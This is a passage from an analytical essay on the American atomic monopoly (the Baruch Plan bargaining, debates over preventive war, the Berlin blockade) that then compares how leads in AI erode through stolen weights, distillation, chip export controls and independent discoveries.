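Four years of monopoly are worth 3.44 units and twenty years are worth 8.78, about 2.6 times as much. A permanent monopoly would be worth 10. An official who expected the monopoly to last twenty years would therefore have wanted much larger concessions in return for giving it up than one who expected four.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have given up a bomb it did not yet have. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 10 units of value on the day it got the bomb, and the United States would lose 10 units because its monopoly had ended. If each year of delay reduces these values by 10 percent, a bomb four years away is worth 6.6 units to the Soviet Union today (10 × 0.9⁴), and one twenty years away is worth 1.2 units (10 × 0.9²⁰).

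Now suppose the Soviet Union offers to abandon its project in return for American concessions, such as early limits on American bombs. Assume that each concession helps the Soviet Union as much as it hurts the United States, and that each country gains 1 extra unit by avoiding an arms race. The United States would then concede at most the damage it expects from a Soviet bomb, plus 1, and the Soviet Union would accept no less than the present value of its bomb, minus 1.

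| Americans expect a Soviet bomb in | Soviet leaders expect it in | Most the United States would concede | Least the Soviet Union would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 years | 7.6 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 20 years | 20 years | 2.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 5 years | 4 years | 6.9 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 20 years | 4 years | 2.2 | 5.6 | No |

In this example, the deal fails because the two sides disagree about how long the monopoly will last, not because it is short or long. The Americans think they have twenty years, while the Soviet leaders think they need only four to build a bomb. Each side then considers the other's terms absurd. The Americans see no reason to concede much to stop a project they don't expect to succeed for two decades, and the Soviet leaders see no reason to give up a nearly finished bomb for small concessions. For a deal to be possible, avoiding an arms race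 would have to be worth about 2.7 units to each side, instead of 1.

Even if both sides had agreed on the forecast, a deal would have required large American concessions if they expected a Soviet bomb soon. If both expect it in four years, the United States has to concede at least 5.6 units, compared with 0.2 if both expect it in twenty. An American official who argued that the monopoly was short was therefore also arguing, perhaps without realizing it, for a much more generous offer than Baruch's.

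The difference in expectations may have been even greater than four years against twenty. The Soviet plan of 1945 called for a test in 1947. If Stalin believed in that date, he expected a bomb in two years, which would have been worth 8.1 units to him, and he would have accepted no less than 7.1 units to give it up. Even an American who accepted the physicists' forecast of five years would have offered at most 6.9. The example also assumes that some offer would have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb and that he would have trusted the United States to honor it. Both assumptions are doubtful.

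### Why the talks failed

Chace thinks that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's approach. In his account, the Cold War undid their plan, which depended on cooperation between the two powers. The records of Baruch's team support part of this view, since they show that the team demanded Soviet disclosure first, refused to discuss alternatives and prepared to blame Moscow for the failure. The records are good evidence that the Baruch Plan had almost no chance, but weaker evidence that a better plan would have succeeded, because that also depended on Stalin.

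Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb before anyone offered him international control. He also seems to have kept the diplomacy separate from the project. On 25 January 1946, the day after the General Assembly created its atomic commission, he met Kurchatov to discuss the bomb (Kurchatov 1946, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov*). Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. The recollection is late, but Gromyko had presented the Soviet case, and nothing Stalin did in 1946 contradicts it.

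The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says Stalin refused partly because he was close to having a bomb and because he did not want to lock in the American advantage. He was not very close, since his first reactor started only days before the vote and the first Soviet test was still 32 months away, though he may have thought he was closer. The second reason is more convincing because it applied however far away his own bomb was.

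Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If Gromyko was right, the American terms and Stalin's resolve to build a bomb are partly the same explanation for the plan's failure, since neither government would give up the bomb without trusting the other to do the same. Chace's argument depends on the idea that an early American offer could have overcome this distrust, but even Stimson's offer would have come after Stalin's decree.

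The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give more weight to the spy scandals. According to a summary of their book by the Rising Powers Initiative, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. That news first broke in February 1946. It cannot have ended American interest in international control, because the government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March and presented a plan in June. The news may have made the terms tougher by giving Truman more reason to choose a negotiator whom conservatives trusted. But Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran came within weeks, so the separate effect of the spy news is hard to measure, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about it.

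Inspection would have been difficult even for governments that trusted each other more. The Joint Chiefs wrote that even a 99 percent effective system would be no guarantee, since a country could divert small amounts of material over a long time. Groves told the August meeting that it would not be hard to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside a large American factory. Inspectors would therefore have needed access to ordinary industry all over the Soviet Union. Stalin objected to foreign missions of any kind, and an inspector who could find a hidden enrichment plant could also find steelworks, airfields and prison camps. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

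This is the most general of the four explanations, because it would have applied no matter who led the negotiations. But it does not by itself show that agreement was impossible. At the August meeting, Admiral Turner was willing to open all American industry if other countries did the same. A Soviet leader less committed to secrecy might have considered such an exchange.

### Whether other terms could have worked

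Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had enough causes that removing one or two would not have prevented it. They think better preparation by the negotiators would probably not have been enough. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and a more accommodating successor had taken over, or if the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

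The Soviet Union might have signed an agreement on other terms. Stimson's covenant asked for no inspectors and would have stopped American production, so Stalin would have risked little by signing it and could then have continued building a bomb in secret. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union and might have learned of the violation only from the Joe-1 test. The United States probably could not have verified any agreement that the Soviet Union could safely accept in 1945 or 1946.

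A treaty that stopped the Soviet bomb was therefore very unlikely while Stalin ruled. The case for a more generous American offer is that the United States would have lost little by making one. It could have suspended bomb-making until the middle of 1947 and kept its plutonium in bars as Bush and Groves had suggested, without giving up much that its air force could use. Stalin would probably have kept working on a bomb, but the offer would have tested his intentions more fairly than Baruch's did.

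## Preventive war and atomic threats

If no treaty could stop the Soviet bomb, the United States could still try force. Between 1945 and 1950, some American officers and officials and a few prominent civilians argued for attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. Many of them had in mind a preventive war, which a state starts to keep a rival from growing stronger, rather than a pre-emptive war, which it starts because it thinks an attack is imminent. Gentile finds that American leaders who advocated preventive war were often cryptic about it, because striking first went against a strong national ideal.

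### The proposals

Groves wrote one of the earliest official statements of the idea of preventive war in a memorandum of 2 January 1946, the first document in the Department of State's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. A "ruthlessly realistic" United States, he wrote, would not let any foreign power have atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country began to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Groves was describing what a ruthless country would do, and he did not ask for an attack on the Soviet Union. He wrote only of destroying a country's atomic plants, not of defeating the country.

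Other officers went further. In a memorandum to the navy's General Board, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, strongly advocated a preventive war with atomic weapons, according to Gentile. Orvil Anderson, an air force general, wrote in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force "intended for our eventual destruction". By this reasoning, destroying that force would be self-defence. Anderson taught this view at the Air War College, which he ran from 1947. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, says he regularly brought in speakers who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

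A related proposal reached Truman through the Bikini board, whose members wanted to revise American ideas of "what constitutes acts of aggression" so that the armed forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs bracketed the relevant paragraphs and told the president that such a change was a political decision for him. In a covering letter, Forrestal explained that it would take a new law redefining aggression and making it the president's duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile treats this as a proposal for preventive war, but most of what the board proposed was pre-emption, since it was mainly worried about an enemy that already had atomic bombs and was about to use them.

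The war plans are also weak evidence that the military wanted to start a war. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) describes Broiler and Trojan as plans for a surprise attack, but the planners assumed the Soviet Union had already started the fighting.

In April 1948 Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if they stayed. He expected the Soviet leaders to give way. That October he told his party's conference that a settlement without bloodshed was more likely if the West made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

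The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, is famous for a blunter remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls this a real example of advocating preventive war, since no Soviet concession could have stopped the bombing. But the remark comes from an article *Life* published in 1957, after von Neumann's death, so it is better evidence of how he talked than of a worked-out proposal.

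The two best-known public statements about preventive war came a year after Joe-1 and two months into the Korean War. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that Americans should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later a newspaper quoted Anderson as saying that he could break up the Soviet Union's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from the Air War College. On 1 September Truman said in a national broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

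### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed using the monopoly even though he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He believed that only a world government with its own armed force could prevent an atomic war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to creating such a government. Perkins and Blitz quote mostly the same statements by Russell but disagree about whether to call his policy preventive war.

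| Date | Statement | What Russell wrote or said | Did he expect the Soviet Union to yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | Only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | He made no demand |
| October 1945 | Magazine article | War would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join a world confederation | He gave no estimate |
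| December 1947 | Talk to the Royal Empire Society | The West should tell Russia to join an alliance or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | Magazine article | The same kind of threat | He ventured no opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist | War would be worthwhile to end communism and set up a world government | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | The West should arm, and if Soviet aggression continued, war before the Soviet bomb would be better than war after it | He hoped that Western strength would prevent war |

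Perkins distinguishes calling for war unconditionally from calling for it only if the Soviet Union refuses international control. He also asks whether the person making the demand expects a refusal. In his reading, Russell never called for war unconditionally. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured war if the Soviet Union refused, while believing it would probably agree. Perkins calls this a form of preventive war, though a less warlike one than Russell's critics describe. He finds only one statement, the letter to Marseille, in which Russell favoured the policy while expecting it to lead to war.

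Blitz rejects the label. He argues that to advocate something is to make it one's goal, whereas Russell wanted to use the threat of war to bring about peace. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, not an execution. Blitz also thinks that the other side's likelihood of complying makes little difference to whether a threat is justified. In April 1948 Russell wrote that he expected a war, but he still ranked a peaceful division of the world above an American victory.

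Blitz is right about Russell's aim, and Russell did differ from von Neumann. But a government that makes such a threat seriously has to be ready to fight. As Russell himself said in 1959, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Perkins is therefore right to care about what Russell expected, because the expected harm from the threat is the harm from a war multiplied by the chance that the Soviet Union doesn't yield. That is a tenth of the harm from a war if the threat has a 90 percent chance of success, and four-fifths if it has a 20 percent chance.

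Two details count against the most peaceful reading of Russell's position. In October 1945 he wrote that if the Soviet Union kept refusing, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find", meaning an incident that would justify war. On 24 November 1947 he told Albert Einstein privately that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one, but nine days later he told the Royal Empire Society that he was inclined to think Russia would give way.

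Russell made the dispute harder to settle by changing his account. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", but in 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true". Perkins argues that the 1953 denial was accurate because Russell was denying that he had called for an unconditional attack. Perkins also suspects that Russell later admitted to the milder policy partly to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille. Blitz thinks repeated questioning confused Russell about what he had said.

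### The argument for fighting early

The case for preventive war has three premises. The Soviet Union will get the bomb. A war with it will then be likely and much worse than a war today. And the United States can win a war today at a bearable price. Let C₁ be the cost of a war now, C₂ the cost of a later war, and p the chance that the later war happens. The argument is that the United States should attack if

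C₁ < p × C₂.

In an invented example, a war now would do 10 units of harm (C₁) and a later war 100 (C₂). Attacking now then does less expected harm if the chance of a later war (p) is above 10 percent. This assumes that a war now would rule out the later one. If it would do so only with probability q, the condition becomes C₁ < q × p × C₂. With q at one half, p has to be above 20 percent.

The premise that the Soviet Union would get the bomb was correct, and almost nobody in Washington disputed it. They disagreed about when.

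It was also reasonable to expect that a later war would be worse, since both sides would have atomic bombs. There was much less evidence that such a war was likely. According to Gentile, early postwar studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years and that one would most probably start through Soviet miscalculation. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed capitalism would collapse anyway. Brodie had already explained why the prospect of retaliation might deter both sides. In 1948 Russell judged a lasting division of the world unlikely, but it stayed divided for about forty years without a war between the two powers.

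That outcome does not prove that the chance of war was small. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and peace could have lasted whether the chance of war was 5 percent or 40 percent. The argument is also hard to dismiss because C₂ was so large. Both countries had tested hydrogen weapons by the mid-1950s, and even a small chance of war with those weapons could outweigh heavy losses in 1948. According to the Office of Net Assessment's study, people will look more favourably on the case for preventive action in the 1940s if a future nuclear war destroys more cities.

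The third premise, that victory would be bearable, was the weakest. The Harmon report gave little reason to expect that atomic bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender or keep the Red Army out of Western Europe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners hoped at best to hold part of Italy or Spain. The United States might then have had to mobilise and invade the Soviet Union, as the planners of Pincher expected. In his letter to Marseille, Russell accepted that a war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries" but still thought the war worthwhile. In public he had suggested that a war in the next year or two might be short.

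Even a victory would only have delayed a Soviet bomb. Many of the physicists would have survived and the ore would have remained, so preventing a bomb would have required controlling Soviet industry for decades. Attacking only the atomic plants would have taken less effort, but in April 1950 the Strategic Air Command still had maps and photographs for fewer than half of its targets, so Anderson's promise to destroy the plants in a week was not credible.

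### Why it seemed safe to wait

A government with a monopoly could also wait a year and decide then. How attractive that looked depended on how soon it expected the rival's bomb. Suppose that a war this year would cost 10 units and a war next year only 8, because the American arsenal would be larger. Suppose also that the United States would not attack once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and that the risk of a later war would then be worth 20 units. If r is the chance of a Soviet bomb within the year, waiting has an expected cost of

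8 × (1 − r) + 20 × r = 8 + 12r.

Waiting is better than attacking if r is below one-sixth, or about 17 percent. An official who expected the monopoly to last another twenty years might put r at 5 percent, and the loss from waiting would be 8.6 units. An official who thought a Soviet bomb equally likely to arrive in each of the next four years would put r at 25 percent. The loss from waiting would then be 11 units, and by this argument the United States should attack at once.

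These numbers are invented, but officials who accepted the longer forecasts faced a similar choice. Five weeks before he wrote his memorandum, Groves had told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet project would take 15 to 20 years. If he believed that, he had no reason to want an attack in 1946, when the United States had nine bombs. In 1949, the CIA's forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 gave officials a similar reason to wait.

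The United States was safest from atomic retaliation when it had the fewest atomic bombs. In mid-1947 the Soviet Union was two years from a test, but the Americans had only 13 bombs. By the time they had hundreds, the Soviet Union could make a few of its own. An official who accepted the argument for waiting also needed a good estimate of r to know when to stop, and the CIA's estimate was still low in the week of the Soviet test.

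### Why Truman's government refused

Truman's objection was partly moral. On 21 July 1948, in the fourth week of the Berlin blockade, he refused to transfer the atomic bombs to the armed forces. According to Lilienthal's diary, he said the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman wrote the memoirs after deterrence had become accepted policy, and may have projected it onto the earlier period. Lilienthal's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

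Truman objected to starting a war, but he was willing to use the bomb. He had ordered the attacks on Japan, and in September 1948 he told Forrestal that he would use it again if he had to. According to the Office of Net Assessment's study, the aversion to starting a war, which most Americans shared, was probably the most important reason for restraint. The study argues that other explanations are incomplete because the government could have changed the conditions they depend on. A shortage of bombs, for example, does not explain why the government did not build more. To start a war after Pearl Harbor, a president would also have needed an incident that made the Soviet Union look like the aggressor.

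NSC 68 contained the fullest official rejection of preventive war. Truman had ordered a review of American strategy in January 1950, and a team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, finished it in April. The team advised against a deliberate attack on the Soviet Union. They thought a powerful atomic blow would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Red Army could still take most of Europe and Asia.

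They also made a moral case, which Blitz quotes. An unprovoked attack was "generally unacceptable to Americans", and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. The Soviet Union might by then have occupied their countries and killed its most outspoken opponents there, so the United States would struggle to build a stable order afterwards. The moral and practical objections were connected because the countries that Americans most wanted to protect were the ones that the Red Army could reach first, and their support would be essential after the war.

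The prospect of occupying Russia was another obstacle. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze's team ruled out unconditional surrender and the subjugation of the Russian people as war aims, even if the Soviet Union started the war. They expected such aims to unite Russians behind Stalin. Limited aims would have made a war easier to end, but a settlement that left the Soviet government in place would probably have left it able to build more bombs, defeating the purpose of a preventive war.

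### Why the talk grew after 1949

People argued for preventive war more often and more openly after the monopoly ended, though the argument should have been strongest while it lasted. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who has called the American nuclear advantage of these years a "wasting asset", attributes the change to the shifting balance of forces. Before Joe-1, the Soviet Union was always several years from being able to attack American cities, and no one could say how many. Afterwards, American officials could give an approximate date. Nitze's team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by mid-1954. The American arsenal had also grown large enough to make a preventive attack conceivable.

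Some of the growth may have been in publicity. Anderson had been giving similar lectures since the late 1940s, but the press took notice only after the Soviet test and the invasion of South Korea.

The government's own policy also became more aggressive, even as it rejected a surprise attack. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, disputes the common view that NSC 68 was a defensive strategy for containing the Soviet Union. NSC 68 called for "calculated and gradual coercion", backed by forces so superior that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a shot being fired. Nitze accepted that this would increase the risk of a general war. In the Nitze biography's milder interpretation, he did not want a huge nuclear arsenal to frighten the Soviet Union into submission and would accept coexistence on tolerable terms. The two readings are partly compatible, because Nitze wanted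 stronger conventional forces as well as more bombs. But the call for coercion is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive plan.

The coercion never happened. Trachtenberg writes that rearmament took two years to transform the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. The Eisenhower administration had settled for an essentially defensive strategy by the end of 1954.

### The Berlin blockade as a test of atomic threats

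Russell and Churchill expected Stalin to give way if the West threatened him while it alone had the bomb. Nobody gave him the ultimatum they wanted, so their prediction was never properly tested. But Stalin had several occasions to respond to American atomic power, the longest of which was the Berlin blockade.

Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes was carrying one in his pocket, and the meeting ended without an agreement. A year later Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. According to the Office of Net Assessment's study, he was in fact very afraid of the American arsenal. If so, he responded by building his own bomb and refusing to look frightened. Kennan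 warned in 1947 that a government can find it harder to yield after a public threat, because yielding would damage its prestige.

The Berlin blockade began in June 1948. The western powers were preparing to create a West German state and had introduced a new currency, and Stalin wanted to stop the plan or force them out of Berlin. The American monopoly did not deter him from cutting off more than two million people in the city's western sectors. He may have judged, correctly, that the United States would not start an atomic war over road and rail access. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy through, but Washington refused to take even that risk.

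In mid-July 1948 about sixty American B-29s flew to bases in Britain. Newspapers called them atomic bombers, since a B-29 had destroyed Hiroshima, and American officials did not correct the impression. But these aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and none went with them. A few days after they arrived, Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the stockpile. The flight was at most a hint that atomic bombers could follow. Stalin may have known that these planes could not carry atomic bombs, since Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, had been working on atomic matters.

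Stalin did not lift the blockade in response. On 2 August he told western ambassadors that he would lift it if Berlin used the Soviet zone's currency, and he pressed them to postpone the West German government. The talks failed, and the blockade lasted another nine months. But although Soviet forces harassed some of the transport aircraft supplying the city, they did not shoot them down, which would have been a simple way to end the airlift.

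The B-29s in Britain may have contributed to this restraint. A Soviet pilot who shot down an American aircraft could have started a war in which only the United States had atomic bombs. But the restraint can be explained without the bombers, because Stalin already knew about the monopoly before they arrived and had other reasons to avoid a war three years after the last one. His behaviour was the same before and after they arrived, which suggests they made little difference.

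The end of the blockade also gives little support to the idea that atomic threats can force concessions. By the spring of 1949 the airlift was delivering more than the city's minimum needs, and a western embargo was hurting eastern Germany. Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May in return for an end to the embargo and another meeting of foreign ministers. Less than two weeks later the West German state was founded. The American stockpile had roughly tripled during the blockade, but Stalin did not know the exact number, and the airlift's success is enough to explain his decision.

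The monopoly probably helped more with deterrence than with coercion. The airlift left Stalin to decide whether to use force, so the United States only had to make him fear what might happen if he attacked it. To force him to lift the blockade with a threat, the United States would have had to convince him that it would start an atomic war unless he backed down, and its European allies would have suffered first. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway concludes that the American bomb probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, since compromise might look like weakness. The events in London and Berlin fit that conclusion well.

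Stalin might have given way to an explicit ultimatum backed by a credible threat to destroy Moscow. No one issued one, so the evidence does not rule this out. But in 1948 the Americans had about fifty bombs with which to make that threat, and they would have had to be willing to carry it out.

Many American officials were more optimistic and believed sending the bombers had helped. In July 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Truman's government sent B-29s to Britain again, and in August it sent nuclear-capable B-29s to Guam. China entered the war that autumn.

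## How AI leads erode, compared with the atomic lead

No treaty or threat stopped the Soviet Union from building the bomb, and it caught up in four years. Leads in artificial intelligence are much shorter. In October 2026, researchers at a Chinese developer estimated that the best American AI models were only three to six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Writers on AI policy still often look to the bomb for guidance, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. The Soviet Union caught up through espionage, published information, captured uranium and its own work. An AI developer can catch up in comparable ways, but how much each one helps is different because the product it has to match is a computer file.

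### Stolen weights

An AI model consists mainly of weights, numbers that computers adjust during training until the model does its tasks well. Training a leading model takes a huge number of AI chips, but running one copy takes very few. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, and perhaps 16 can run it comfortably. A thief with 80,000 such chips could run about 5,000 copies once engineers had adapted the software.

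Even with Klaus Fuchs's sketch of the bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to make one. Stealing an AI model's weights is more like stealing a finished bomb, except that the thief can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow.

But whoever steals a model still needs enough chips, data and skilled staff to train the next one. A thief without them starts to fall behind again immediately, because the owner keeps working on a successor. The thief can slow this by using the stolen model to produce training material or help its researchers.

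Training methods, like the bomb plans, are of little use without an industry, but a developer that already has the chips can apply them to every later model. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz summarises, argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The history of the bomb supports this for ideas, since Fuchs and Hall needed only their memories and a few sheets of paper, but it is weaker evidence about weights. A terabyte takes about 28 hours to copy over a network at ten megabytes a second, so a company that limits and monitors its outgoing traffic has a chance to notice weights being copied, though it has no similar way to detect an employee remembering how a model was trained.

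American export rules now concentrate on chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department removed its export classification for model weights in November 2026. The department had created the classification in January 2025 and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing it. Removing the classification probably makes little difference to the theft of weights, because export licensing only restrains people who comply with it.

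### Learning from a rival's product

The Smyth Report showed the world which problems the Manhattan Project had solved. AI developers publish this kind of information all the time, and some also release their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can run and modify these open-weight models. The best are now Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models, so a lead over the nearest rival lasts about as long as a lead over everyone else. In the atomic case, the two leads were very different, since Britain, the third country to test a bomb, did so more than three years after the Soviet Union.

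A developer can also learn from a model whose weights are secret. In distillation, it buys access to a stronger model, collects that model's answers to many questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, says researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek discussed in October what would happen if they could no longer do this. They thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen from three to six months to nine months.

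If the DeepSeek researchers are right, distillation removes between a third and two-thirds of the gap that would otherwise exist. Atomic espionage probably removed less, between a fifth and a third, by shortening a monopoly of five or six years to four. The comparison is rough because the DeepSeek figure comes from an internal discussion and nobody has published the reasoning behind it, although the researchers do have direct experience of how much the American models help them.

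Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers told The Information that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. Some of those accounts will belong to honest customers, who will get weaker answers too. The companies could protect their lead better by selling nothing, but they need the revenue to pay for training. The United States did not depend on selling the bomb and kept it for itself.

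Distillation alone is a poor way to overtake a leader, because the student model mostly learns what the teacher model can already do. It helps a follower stay close, but the follower then depends on the leader continuing to sell access to its models.

### Chips and uranium

The United States has tried to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips, much as the Combined Development Trust tried to withhold uranium from the Soviet Union. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted exports of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips like fissile material, as a scarce physical input that governments can count and control.

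Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of the effect. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and the data centre is probably one of the largest in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They measured the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They identified which buildings were running from water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around moving fans. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

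They estimate that Horinger has 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with a combined capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Other figures from Epoch AI allow a rough conversion of this lead in stock into time. In August 2024, the largest site in the world had computing capacity equivalent to 80,000 H100s. Horinger reached 81,000 in August 2026, so on this measure it was two years behind. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for Horinger in early 2028. If the doubling continued at that rate, Horinger would then have less than 3 percent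 of the largest site's capacity. Such fast growth may not last, and China could build larger sites elsewhere.

The gap is larger still between whole countries' chip industries. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Using domestic memory alone, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much capacity as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 percent.

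Denying chips should work better than denying uranium did. Once the Soviet Union had enough uranium for its first reactors, a shortage could no longer delay its first bomb. AI has no such fixed requirement, because the computing capacity needed for a competitive model keeps rising. China can use a larger number of weaker chips, much as the Soviet Union mined poor ore, and it has plenty of electricity to run them. But the memory shortage limits how many chips it can make.

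Chips are harder to control than uranium in one way, because people can use them from another country. Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. These data centres were in plain view, and for years American rules allowed much of this renting. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about a million H100s in 2026, or twelve Horingers, and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Parekh, the Chinese company Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model.

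The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of capacity to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 760 H100s, or less than a hundredth of Horinger's capacity. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies can still try to get access through proxies, and the rule depends partly on what the exporter knows. But the forecast of 2.8 million predates the rule and is now probably too high.

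A government can also give away a lead in chips by allowing exports. In December 2025, the American government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia stopped selling to China in November 2026. By then Beijing was blocking imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips, whereas the Soviet Union never refused foreign uranium to encourage its own mining.

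A country whose largest data centre is two years behind has models only a few months behind. Rented chips, distillation and published methods explain part of the difference. American companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers rather than to improve models. The data-centre gap is therefore a poor guide to the current lead in models, but it may be a better guide to the future lead now that the United States is restricting both rented chips and distillation. If the gap in models stays at six months or less through 2027, chips will have mattered less than the designers of these controls believe.

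### Two refutations in one week

Rivals can also make the same discovery independently. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT: deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a given formula. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, so adding variables soon makes the problem impractical to solve.

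On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method that proves this false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that by 28 October Anthropic had released its own refutation and two outside researchers had posted simpler proofs. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core method to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

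The hypothesis had stood for 27 years before two companies refuted it in the same month. Most likely, both had just used similar methods and chips to train models strong enough to do so. If so, one such company's lead over another can last only days or weeks, at least in mathematics.

However, results that come close together are not always independent. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a bitter dispute followed (Fortune, 2026). According to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up his method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with an Anthropic mathematician. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Even a rumour that a rival is close can help, because it shows which problem is worth the effort, just as Hiroshima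 showed that the bomb was worth pursuing.

Mathematical results may also make AI companies look closer together than they are. Companies publish proofs for the credit, and anyone can compare the dates. But a company that found a much better way to train models would have good reason to keep it secret, so its lead would not appear in any comparison of publications.

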